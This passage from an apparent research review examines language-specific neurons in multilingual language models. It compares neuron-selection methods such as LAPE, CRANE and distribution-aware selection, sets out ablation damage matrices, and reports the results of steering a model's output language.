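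Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning removes the early peak by moving the processing of input languages into the shared representation. They did not test base versions of their models, and they acknowledge that their comparison with Tang and colleagues is indirect. Llama 3.1 and BLOOM are evidence against this explanation, because neither had been instruction-tuned and both have few language-specific neurons in their early layers. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, found the reverse in a Mistral model, which had a clear early peak despite further training on maths problems in many languages. A better test would apply the same method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model.

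Training data may be a better explanation. Each of the six languages other than English made up less than 0.2% of Llama 2's training text. About 5% of Llama 3.1's training text was not English, and BLOOM's was much more balanced across languages. SmolLM3 officially supports only three of the seven languages. Language-specific neurons therefore seem more common in early layers when most of the tested languages were rare in training. Perhaps the model's vocabulary breaks words in rare languages into many small pieces, which the early layers have to put back together. XGLM does not fit this pattern well, because Kojima and colleagues found language-specific units in its early layers even though each language they tested made up at least 4% of its training text. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

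### Which languages share neurons

Kojima and colleagues' lists overlap only slightly, but more than expected by chance. In the smallest XGLM model, two random lists of 2,000 neurons would share about 18, and the actual lists share between 21 and 93 (less than 5%). French and Chinese share the most, with 93, while French and Spanish share 57 and Chinese and Japanese only 27. These numbers are hard to interpret as similarity between languages because each list combines neurons with unusually high and unusually low values, so a neuron that is high for French and low for Chinese could be on both lists.

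Armstrong and colleagues measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The result was at most 0.003 for every pair among English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Two random lists of the same size would score about 0.010, so the real lists overlap less than expected by chance. This is partly due to how they score neurons, because each neuron's four shares add up to one and a high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese. Their lists for academic subjects also had little overlap, although none of those neurons strongly preferred one subject. Low overlap alone is therefore poor evidence that a model processes languages separately.

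LAPE finds more sharing, and the pattern better matches similarities between languages. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, and suggested that shared characters were the reason. In *Language Arithmetics*, 290 of the 420 Swedish neurons in Llama 3.1 were also Danish neurons, and 250 of the 363 Dutch neurons were also Afrikaans neurons. Languages with non-Latin scripts shared few neurons with those written in Latin letters.

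*Language Arithmetics* also reports that languages with non-Latin scripts have more neurons, such as 1,492 for Tibetan and 781 for Hindi. Script cannot be the only factor, because Russian (394) and Arabic (400) have fewer than Swedish or Maltese (617), which use Latin letters.

In Tang and colleagues' counts, the average selected neuron was on 1.4 language lists in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1.5 in the 70-billion-parameter version. These counts do not show that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language, as Tang and colleagues concluded from their ablation results.

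Distribution-aware selection separates neurons specific to one language from those shared by a group of languages. Chinese has the highest proportion of shared neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (93%, or 376 of 403), SmolLM3 (88%) and Qwen3 4B (83%). In Llama, 232 of the 376 are shared only with Japanese. The shared proportion in that model is 60% for Japanese, 20% for French and 8% for Indonesian. Some of the neurons shared only by Chinese and Japanese may simply detect Latin letters, however, since the other five languages all use them.

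Similarity is probably only one reason that languages share neurons. In Llama 3.1 and SmolLM3, the most common group that includes English is English, French and Spanish, while in Qwen3 it is English and Chinese. The paper attributes this to Qwen3's heavy specialisation in Chinese, which would mean that two unrelated languages can share neurons because the model performs well in both.

Zhao and colleagues found that languages shared far fewer neurons in BLOOMZ, a model built for 46 languages, than in Mistral or the Llama 2-based chatbot Vicuna. This does not support a simple version of the argument that models share neurons to save capacity, since we might then expect more sharing in models that cover more languages. However, BLOOMZ is only one model, and its training differed in other ways.

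### Specific, related and general neurons

Zhang and colleagues divided neurons into three classes by how many of ten languages they are highly active in. A language-specific neuron is highly active in one, a language-related neuron in two to nine, and a general neuron in all ten. They set the threshold for high activity at the top 5% of all activation probabilities, as Tang and colleagues did. They measured activity on answers to maths problems rather than on Wikipedia articles. The problems were translations of each other, so differences in subject are less of a concern.

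In the Mistral model that Zhang and colleagues studied, specific and related neurons are both common in the first layers, almost absent from the middle, and common again near the end. General neurons dominate the middle layers. Their number is lowest just before the final layer and highest in the final layer itself. The researchers suggest that this last rise reflects the vocabulary that all languages share. Maths answers may exaggerate the rise, because digits and symbols are the same in every language.

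They then studied alignment training, which here means training a model to answer in other languages as well as it does in English. For each question, the model wrote several answers in another language. A translation model estimated how well each matched the English answer, and further training taught the model to prefer the better matches. Afterwards, the model had fewer specific neurons and more related and general ones.

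The change also occurred in languages left out of the training. When Zhang and colleagues aligned only Chinese and German with English, these two languages lost an average of 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 language-related ones. The other languages lost an average of 36 and gained 205. Average accuracy on the maths problems rose from 57.8% to 63.6% across the ten languages. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that the newly shared neurons helped the languages left out of the training, but they did not test this by ablating those neurons.

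The shift is also small. The languages other than English had an average of 613 specific neurons before alignment, so a loss of 37 is about 6%. Alignment changed the list of specific neurons less than switching to a different set of maths problems did. The lists from before and after alignment overlapped by 96%, while the lists from two different sets of problems overlapped by 81%.

Alignment training did not remove the early peak. The number of specific and related neurons in the early layers increased, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would predict a decrease if alignment training worked like instruction tuning.

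### Why English has so few neurons

In the largest Llama 2 model, LAPE assigned 836 neurons to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other languages. Almost three quarters of the English neurons were in the first two or last four layers. Zhang and colleagues also found fewer neurons specific to English, 46 compared with an average of 613 for other languages.

Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer specialised neurons because it dominates the training data. Their counts for BLOOM broadly fit this: English made up 34% of the training data and had 445 neurons, the fewest of any language, while Indonesian made up 1.4% and had 2,823. The fit is not exact, since Vietnamese made up only 3% and had 551. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that English has many neurons, but other languages use almost all of them too, so they count as general.

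By contrast, Zhao and colleagues inferred that English had many neurons of its own because it shared few with other languages. But a short list of English neurons could also produce a small overlap, and their method makes a short list likely because it requires English neurons to be important on far more texts than neurons for other languages.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* shows that LAPE also overlooks English neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, whereas the new method assigned 188 to English alone, 70% of which have a negative average value on English text. Mean-patching these 188 neurons raised the NLL on English Wikipedia by 1.47 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. Setting them to zero raised the NLL by only 0.011 nats, because their values on English text are already close to zero. Neither intervention had much effect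 when applied to LAPE's 61 neurons.

Shifting random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount raised the NLL on English by only 0.010, so the large effect is not simply a result of pushing neurons away from their normal values. The English count of 188 is less unusual than LAPE's results suggested. It is close to the counts for Vietnamese (199) and Japanese (247), although French has 780 and Indonesian 915.

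It is less clear what these neurons do. Mean-patching raises most of them to their usual values on other languages. This might remove something the model needs to process English, or it might make the model predict words in another language. If the second explanation is right, many of these "English" neurons signal that a text is not in English, and the model defaults to English without that signal. The 1.47 nats would then measure the effect of a false signal, and would not show that English takes up capacity of its own.

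## What breaks when the neurons are switched off

A neuron may respond mainly to French without being necessary to the model's performance. To test whether a language's neurons are necessary, researchers ablate all the neurons on that language's list at once and test the model on several languages. They usually present the results as a damage matrix, a table with a row for each language whose neurons they ablated and a column for each language they tested. If every language depends on its own neurons, the damage is greatest along the diagonal.

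### The first damage matrices

Tang and colleagues set the neurons selected by LAPE to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. In Llama 2 7B, the large increases were mainly in the language whose neurons had been switched off. Chinese and Japanese were an exception, since removing either language's neurons also harmed the other. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed the same general pattern. In a further test on French, the researchers selected up to 10% of all neurons instead of 1%. Removing the French neurons then harmed French much more, but had fairly little effect on other languages except Spanish.

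They also asked Llama 2 70B open-ended questions in six languages and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. The first row of the table gives the intact model's ratings, and the other rows show how much each rating changed after ablation:

| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rating) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
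| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

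Each language's rating fell furthest when the model lost that language's own neurons. Chinese had the largest fall, from 4.30 to 2.46. Removing a language's neurons lowered that language's rating by 1.39 points on average, but it also lowered the other languages' ratings by an average of 0.63 points each. Removing random neurons made almost no difference on average. Without the Spanish neurons, the French rating fell by 1.62 points, nearly as much as without the French ones. Without the Vietnamese neurons, the French and Spanish ratings each fell by about a point, slightly more than the Vietnamese rating did.

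In one example, the researchers asked the model in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest. With its Chinese neurons switched off, the model answered in Traditional characters, repeated a sentence in English and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name. The answer was still about an excited climber on the summit. In this case at least, switching off the neurons seems to have impaired how the model wrote the answer, but not its ability to interpret the question.

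### Testing three stages of processing

Zhao and colleagues reported a sharper drop in performance. They took the neurons that PLND had selected for French, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, set them to zero, and asked the model to summarise articles in that language. These neurons made up only about 0.13% of the total, counting attention units. The summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary in the same order. Vicuna's average score fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. When the same number of random neurons were removed instead, Vicuna scored 26.7.

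Zhao and colleagues say that the models no longer produced meaningful text. The score alone could not show this, because a good English summary of a Chinese article would also score close to zero. These results cover only the language whose neurons the researchers switched off, so they show that the neurons matter for that language but not that they are specific to it.

Zhao and colleagues used further ablations to test a hypothesis about how models handle languages other than English. The hypothesis is that the early layers interpret the question and convert it into English, the middle layers solve the task, and the last layers convert the answer back. In the middle layers, attention would be used to reason in English and feed-forward blocks to retrieve knowledge in many languages. For each stage, they chose a task that should depend on it and removed the language neurons from different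 parts of the model. If the hypothesis is right, removing the neurons for the relevant stage should harm performance in other languages but not in English.

The table shows scores before and after ablation. The English scores are averages over the ablations of the other languages' neurons.

| Task | Neurons removed | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
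|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Early layers | 57.5 → 56.5 | 53.9 → 46.0 | 57.1 → 56.2 | 55.6 → 48.3 |
| Reading comprehension | Middle layers | 57.5 → 40.9 | 53.9 → 38.6 | 57.1 → 53.2 | 55.6 → 47.0 |
| Maths | Middle layers | 20.4 → 7.2 | 13.1 → 3.4 | 46.0 → 38.2 | 26.3 → 18.4 |
| Maths | All except middle attention | 20.4 → 19.0 | 13.1 → 7.8 | 46.0 → 46.2 | 26.3 → 18.3 |
| Knowledge | Middle attention | 57.8 → 33.7 | 39.5 → 30.3 | 61.7 → 51.2 | 37.5 → 28.9 |
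| Knowledge | Middle feed-forward | 57.8 → 57.5 | 39.5 → 37.5 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 37.5 → 35.1 |
| Summarisation | Last layers | 13.1 → 13.1 | 26.6 → 25.7 | 13.5 → 13.8 | 25.8 → 24.3 |

The evidence is best for the early layers, where removing neurons lowered reading comprehension scores by seven or eight points in the other languages and only about one point in English. This is partly circular because Zhao and colleagues decided which layers counted as early by looking for the largest drop in Chinese and the smallest in English on the same benchmark. In Vicuna, removing neurons from the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by 0.4 points, while removing them from the first eight lowered it by 10.6, so they chose eight. But scores in German and Spanish, which they did not use for this choice, still fell by about ten and three points respectively.

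Removing neurons from the middle layers also hurt performance in English, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that the models solve tasks in English. A simpler explanation is that PLND's lists can include neurons the model needs for every language. In Vicuna, removing the "Spanish" neurons in the middle layers cut reading comprehension from 55.7% to 28.6% in Spanish and from 57.5% to 29.5% in English, so these neurons are not specific to Spanish.

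The evidence that attention and feed-forward blocks do different jobs is weaker. On the knowledge task, removing feed-forward neurons lowered scores only in the other languages, as the hypothesis predicts, but by just about two points. Removing attention neurons lowered those languages' scores by about nine points. For maths, Zhao and colleagues removed every language neuron except those in the middle layers' attention, and the other languages lost five to eight points. This also removed the language neurons in the early layers, so perhaps the models failed to understand the questions.

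Removing neurons from the last layers lowered the other languages' summarisation scores by only about one point, though the researchers left neurons associated with English in place for this test. The collapse after removing the full lists must therefore have come largely from damage in other layers, or from damage in several places at once.

### CRANE and the problem of scoring selectivity

Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that researchers should select neurons by how much they contribute to the model's predictions, rather than by how active they are. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's output and divides the credit for that output among the components of each earlier layer, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. The method gives every neuron a relevance score R for each text.

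They then calculate the kurtosis of each neuron's scores in each language:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high if most scores are close together and a few are far away. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 1. Le and Li select neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language and low in the others. CRANE therefore favours neurons that matter a great deal on a few texts, and it can miss one that contributes steadily to every Vietnamese sentence.

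Le and Li introduce a score, LangSpec-F1, to compare methods. It uses D, the drop in accuracy in the target language; D′, the largest drop in any other language; and S, the original accuracy in the target language. Increases in accuracy count as drops of zero.

precision = D / (D + D′)

recall = D / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tested Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, setting the selected neurons to zero. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. Each random set contains as many neurons as the corresponding language's set.

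| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
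| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

The neurons LAPE selected scored close to zero, below random neurons in all three languages. This seriously challenges the claim that the model needs these neurons to process a language. But CRANE's own results are less selective than its scores suggest.

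Its best score was a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47, for Vietnamese. Removing the "Vietnamese" neurons lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English, so precision is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58 and recall is 14.9/37.2 = 0.40. English accuracy fell from 45.8% to 35.2%. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%, and English lost about half of its margin above that level. Removing the "English" neurons had almost the same effect on English and Chinese as removing the "Vietnamese" ones.

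The formula allows this because it rewards damage of any kind. If a model starts with the same accuracy in every language and an ablation halves it in all of them, precision and recall are both 0.5, so LangSpec-F1 is also 0.5, higher than any result in the table. An ablation that removes 5% of one language's accuracy and leaves the others unchanged would score only 0.10. Random neurons probably beat LAPE because ablating them did some damage in every language, while ablating LAPE's neurons did hardly any.

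CRANE's Chinese neurons also scored below random ones, and removing them harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese. The languages are also hard to compare because each had a different test. The Vietnamese questions test reading comprehension, while the English and Chinese ones are exam questions, so some of the differences between languages may come from the tasks.

The best evidence for CRANE comes from the chat version of the same model. Le and Li removed the neurons they had found in the base model, without selecting new ones. Removing the Vietnamese set cut accuracy in Vietnamese from 40.7% to 28.7%, but in English only from 47.2% to 44.3%. The effect was much more selective than in the base model, yet LangSpec-F1 was slightly lower, at 0.43.

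### Perplexity, writing and multiple choice

Le and Li may disagree with Tang and colleagues partly because they used different tests. If ablation makes the model favour English words, perplexity on Vietnamese text rises even if the model still understands it. Writing an answer also requires the model to produce the right language, while a multiple-choice test only requires it to rank the options. If ablation divides the probability of every option by ten, the total negative log-likelihood of each rises by 2.3 nats, but the ranking and the accuracy stay the same.

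*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied several tests to the same neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, mean-patching single-language neurons raised the NLL in the target language by 1.20 nats on average, which more than triples perplexity. Accuracy on Belebele, the reading comprehension benchmark that Le and Li used for Vietnamese, fell by 4.9 points from 47.0%. Accuracy on maths problems that required written reasoning fell by 9.4 points. Average accuracy in the other languages hardly changed on either benchmark. The neurons therefore matter for more than predicting the next word, although a large rise in perplexity can accompany a modest loss of accuracy.

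Le and Li's results also depend on the test. When they had a language model rate free-form answers, removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons from the base model lowered the Vietnamese rating by 0.21 points and the English rating by 1.10. The Vietnamese rating had little room to fall, since it started at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 10. LangSpec-F1 fell to 0.13 for the Vietnamese set and rose to 0.46 for the Chinese set.

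The type of test can't explain all the differences in results, however. Removing LAPE's Chinese neurons raised Le and Li's rating for Chinese answers from 2.37 to 2.67, whereas Tang and colleagues saw a large fall with a similar rating method. Le and Li used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues rated answers from the 70-billion-parameter version. LAPE's neurons can also matter on multiple-choice tests. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, mean-patching them in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the target language's Belebele score by 2.8 points, with almost no loss in other languages. Le and Li's near-zero scores are therefore not enough to conclude that LAPE finds nothing the model needs.

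### Languages compared with school subjects

Armstrong and colleagues found larger and cleaner effects than the 2024 studies. For each of English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, they set the most selective 2% of neurons to zero and measured the increase in negative log-likelihood (NLL). They then subtracted the increase caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. Tang and colleagues removed a much smaller share, only about 0.3% of neurons for French in Llama 2 70B.

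| Model | Average damage to the target (nats) | Average damage to the other three (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

Damage of 1.82 nats multiplies perplexity by about 6, and damage of 3.37 nats multiplies it by 29. The negative values mean that removing selective neurons did slightly less harm to the other three than removing random ones.

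The damage seems to increase with model size, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on these neurons. But the increase in Mistral comes from Chinese, where the damage was 8.58 nats. Mistral's average for the other three languages is 1.63 nats, less than the average for the smallest model. The models also come from three different developers, so they differ in more than size.

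The paper gives inconsistent figures for the damage caused by removing 2% of neurons, about 94% of the maximum in one place and 72% in another. For Chinese in Mistral, the figure is 92%, and removing just 0.5% of neurons caused 6.09 nats of damage. Whether the correct figure is 94% or 72%, a small share of neurons accounts for most of the effect.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with four groups of school and university subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, elementary science, and humanities and social sciences. No neuron in any of the three models had more than 60% of its activity in one subject, whereas 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed that threshold for a language or code. The models still distinguished subjects internally. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values) identified the subject with more than 85% accuracy.

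They describe the damage from removing subject neurons as flat, but their numbers suggest some selectivity. Accuracy fell by 0.121 to 0.181 on the target subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 on the others, apparently as fractions of all questions. They say the ratio between the two never exceeded 2.4. This can't be right if the ranges are correct, because the model that lost an average of 0.031 on other subjects must have a ratio of at least 0.121/0.031 = 3.9. They also measured damage to subjects with multiple-choice questions but damage to languages with NLL. Since accuracy can stay the same while NLL rises, measuring NLL on texts about each subject would make the comparison fairer.

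They attribute the difference to languages using different tokens. When a model trains on Chinese text, the updates mostly affect the parameters that help it predict Chinese tokens and change those for English much less. Over billions of tokens, this produces neurons that specialise in Chinese. By contrast, English texts about biology and physics share most of their words, so training on either updates many of the same parameters. If this explanation is right, languages that share many tokens with English should have weaker language-specific neurons.

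The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that LAPE selects almost completely different neurons for Hindi in its own script than for Hindi in Latin letters. But Armstrong and colleagues did not test it by training models on different data.

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) applied LAPE's formula to texts from six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers about values, and poetry. About 57% of the culture neurons they found were not on the list of neurons for the associated language. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only these neurons raised perplexity 76% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons, mainly on texts from the same culture. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

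However, the texts for each culture seem to be largely in its own language. Some of the "German culture" neurons could therefore be German-language neurons that respond to informal or literary German and that LAPE did not identify using Wikipedia text. Texts about German culture in English, and about other cultures in German, would help to distinguish culture neurons from language neurons.

### Removing what languages share

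In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) did the opposite experiment, removing individual weights shared across languages instead of language-specific neurons. To find the important weights, they fine-tuned each model on English, Chinese and French and multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change to the weight would affect the loss. They called the weights that were important in all three languages the shared core, and set the top 1% to zero across all layers.

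In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than if the model had given equal probability to each of its roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries. Its internal vectors for the three languages, which had formed separate clusters, largely merged. Simple classifiers could also extract less information about sentence structure from the vectors in all three languages.

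Removing the weights important mainly for one language did much less harm. The vectors for that language shifted but stayed separate from the others. Cui and colleagues also used the models' internal vectors to predict brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the shared core reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60%. Removing the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest for its native speakers. Removing the English weights also affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and removing the French weights affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

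These results suggest that each language depends far more on shared components than on components specific to it. They aren't directly comparable with Armstrong and colleagues' results, because 1% of weights is not equivalent to 1% of neurons. Armstrong and colleagues also excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons from every ablation, because removing them damages everything. Their clean diagonal therefore comes from a model whose most active shared neurons are intact.

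The shared core's function is less clear. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme damage might reflect a general breakdown of the model's internal states. They suggest removing different amounts of the core to see how the damage grows, and comparing ablations that cause the same overall loss of performance.

### How the replacement value changes the result

The main result of *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* is that mean-patching its single-language neurons causes up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as mean-patching LAPE's on the same Wikipedia text (5.4 times on translated sentences). The table gives the rise in NLL, in nats, for each kind of ablation on Llama 3.1 8B.

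| Target language | LAPE, set to zero | LAPE, mean-patched | Distribution-aware, set to zero | Distribution-aware, mean-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
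| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

Mean-patching the new method's neurons causes about twice as much total damage as mean-patching LAPE's, even though there are about a third fewer of them. When the researchers set neurons to zero instead, LAPE's cause slightly more total damage, and the new method's advantage per neuron falls from 4.9 times to 2.4 times. The new method's neurons still have more effect individually, but about half of that advantage depends on the ablation method.

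Most of the Chinese neurons count as shared, which is the only reason the Chinese result looks like a failure. Mean-patching the 232 neurons shared only by Chinese and Japanese raised the NLL by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 nats in Japanese.

The Spanish results are harder to explain. Mean-patching did eleven times as much damage as zeroing. This is surprising because the Spanish neurons' average value on other languages is −0.01, so the two methods should be nearly the same for a typical neuron. The extra damage probably comes from a minority of neurons that are normally active on other languages. Mean-patching switches these on while the model reads Spanish, which may act as a false signal that the text is in another language. As with the English neurons, the damage would overstate how much the model needs the Spanish neurons to process Spanish.

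Neither method is simply correct, but if both cause similar damage, as for LAPE's Japanese neurons, the result is easier to trust.

### Random controls and backup neurons

Most studies compare their selected neurons with the same number of random ones. This is a weak control because many random neurons are rarely active on the text being tested, so switching them off changes little, whereas LAPE selects only neurons that are often active in at least one language. To show that selectivity matters, researchers should also switch off neurons that are equally active in the target language but respond just as much to other languages.

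*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* used a stricter control for every language, the same one it used for its English neurons. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised the NLL by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and harmed the target language no more than the others. But shifts that are equal relative to each neuron's usual variation may not move the residual stream equally far. The control also can't rule out that shifting the selected neurons raises the NLL by giving the model a false signal about language, because random neurons are unlikely to give one.

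Ablation can also underestimate a neuron's importance if other neurons have the same function. The same paper's results suggest that this happens. It divided its single-language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B into 989 that LAPE had also selected and 1,983 that LAPE had not. Mean-patching the two groups separately raised the NLL by 0.27 and 0.30 nats, but mean-patching them together raised it by 1.20, more than twice the sum of the separate increases. Either group seems able to partly compensate for the loss of the other. A small effect from removing a few neurons is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use them.

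A damage matrix also covers only the abilities that researchers test. In Armstrong and colleagues' matrix, removing selective neurons had almost no effect, on average, outside the target. But when they gave their models 150 maths problems in English, removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, so neurons that look specific to code are evidently also useful for maths. Removing the English neurons made little difference in Qwen and Mistral but lowered Llama's score by 13 points.

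The same might be true of neurons for a language. Removing the Chinese neurons from Llama lowered its score on the English maths problems by 10 points, compared with about 1 point in Qwen and a slight gain in Mistral. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the models were trained on different amounts of Chinese maths. This seems doubtful, since Qwen's developer trained it mainly on English and Chinese text. With only 150 problems, a difference of 10 points could also be partly chance. A larger test could settle whether these neurons are used only for Chinese or also for other work.

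## Turning the neurons on and retraining them

Ablation shows what a model loses without a language's neurons. Researchers can also steer the model by holding each of these neurons at its typical value for the target language while the model writes. This tests whether the neurons can make the model write in that language.

### Changing the output language

For each of six languages, Kojima and colleagues fixed 2,000 neurons at their median values on texts in that language. They then generated 100 texts per language without a prompt, so the model could write about anything in any language. An automatic classifier identified the language of each text. The table shows the average percentage of texts in the target language. "High" neurons have unusually high values on texts in that language, and "low" neurons have unusually low ones.

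| Model | No steering | High neurons only | Low neurons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

Much of the steering effect comes from the low neurons, many of which LAPE would miss. In BLOOM, steering with only the low neurons for Chinese raised the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 89%, while steering with only the high ones reduced it to 1%.

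Llama 2 was much harder to steer. It already wrote English 83% of the time, and the average for the other languages rose from 1% to 25%. About 90% of its training text was English, so it may have a stronger default language than the other models. The fixed quota of 2,000 neurons could also matter, because it is a much smaller share of the units in Llama 2 7B than in XGLM 564M.

These percentages are a poor measure of the text's quality. One of XGLM's "Spanish" texts was just a list of South American countries, several of them repeated.

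Tang and colleagues applied steering to a practical problem, Llama 2's habit of answering in the wrong language. They raised the neurons for the language of the question to their average value on that language, and GPT-4 again rated the answers. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Language | Answers in the right language | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% → 99% | 4.30 → 4.57 |
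| French | 73% → 90% | 4.19 → 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% → 93% | 3.51 → 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% → 97% | 3.70 → 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% → 99% | 4.16 → 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% → 100% | 2.86 → 2.91 |

Tang and colleagues call the improvement in quality remarkable, but the average rating rose only from 3.79 to 3.95. In their ablation tests, switching off random neurons raised the Indonesian rating by 0.26, more than twice as much as steering did. With steering, only the Spanish rating rose by clearly more than 0.26.

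### Does steering change the content?

The gap between the two columns suggests that these neurons control which language the model writes in more than what it says. Before steering, most answers to the Indonesian questions were in another language, but they were apparently about as good as those after steering. However, this interpretation depends on whether GPT-4 marked down answers in the wrong language. If it did, the ratings should have risen once the language was right, so a flat rating could mean that the content got worse.

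Translation is a better test because the output can be compared with a correct answer. Kojima and colleagues asked models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. With its German neurons held at their German values, Llama 2 7B wrote German 66% of the time instead of never, and its BLEU score rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM went from writing no German to writing it 38% of the time, but its BLEU score stayed at zero because it tended to write only the word "Deutsch". BLOOM wrote German 56% of the time, but its text was often unrelated to the English sentence. Steering therefore seems to select a language without giving the model any ability to translate into it.

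Steering can also lower a model's score. When the prompt named German, Llama scored 32.8 without steering and 24.4 with its German neurons held constant, although almost all of its output was in German either way. For Japanese, the score fell from 24.3 to 19.7. A neuron's value normally varies from word to word, and holding it constant may remove information that the model needs to choose the right German word. The neurons may therefore affect wording as well as the choice of language.

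Naming a language in the prompt also made steering towards other languages much less effective. When the prompt asked for German, turning on the Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese neurons produced the corresponding language at most 3% of the time. But when the prompt asked for Japanese, turning on the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time, possibly because the two languages share many neurons in this model.

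*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests language and content together, using 70 questions in 32 languages. A classifier checks whether each answer is in the target language, and another language model rates its relevance to the question. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two results:

score = 2 × (share in the right language) × relevance / (share in the right language + relevance)

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering with LAPE neurons scored 80.1 on average and 96.5 for French. A score of 96.5 requires both the share of answers in French and their relevance to be above 93%. Steering can therefore change the language of an answer while keeping it relevant, at least for well-resourced languages.

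It worked badly for Tibetan (7.6), Maltese (20.8) and Georgian (27.4). Asking for Georgian in the prompt scored 80.3, so the model can write Georgian, but these neurons are not enough to make it do so. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) reviews other research and similarly concludes that language and meaning are easier to separate in languages a model has trained on extensively.

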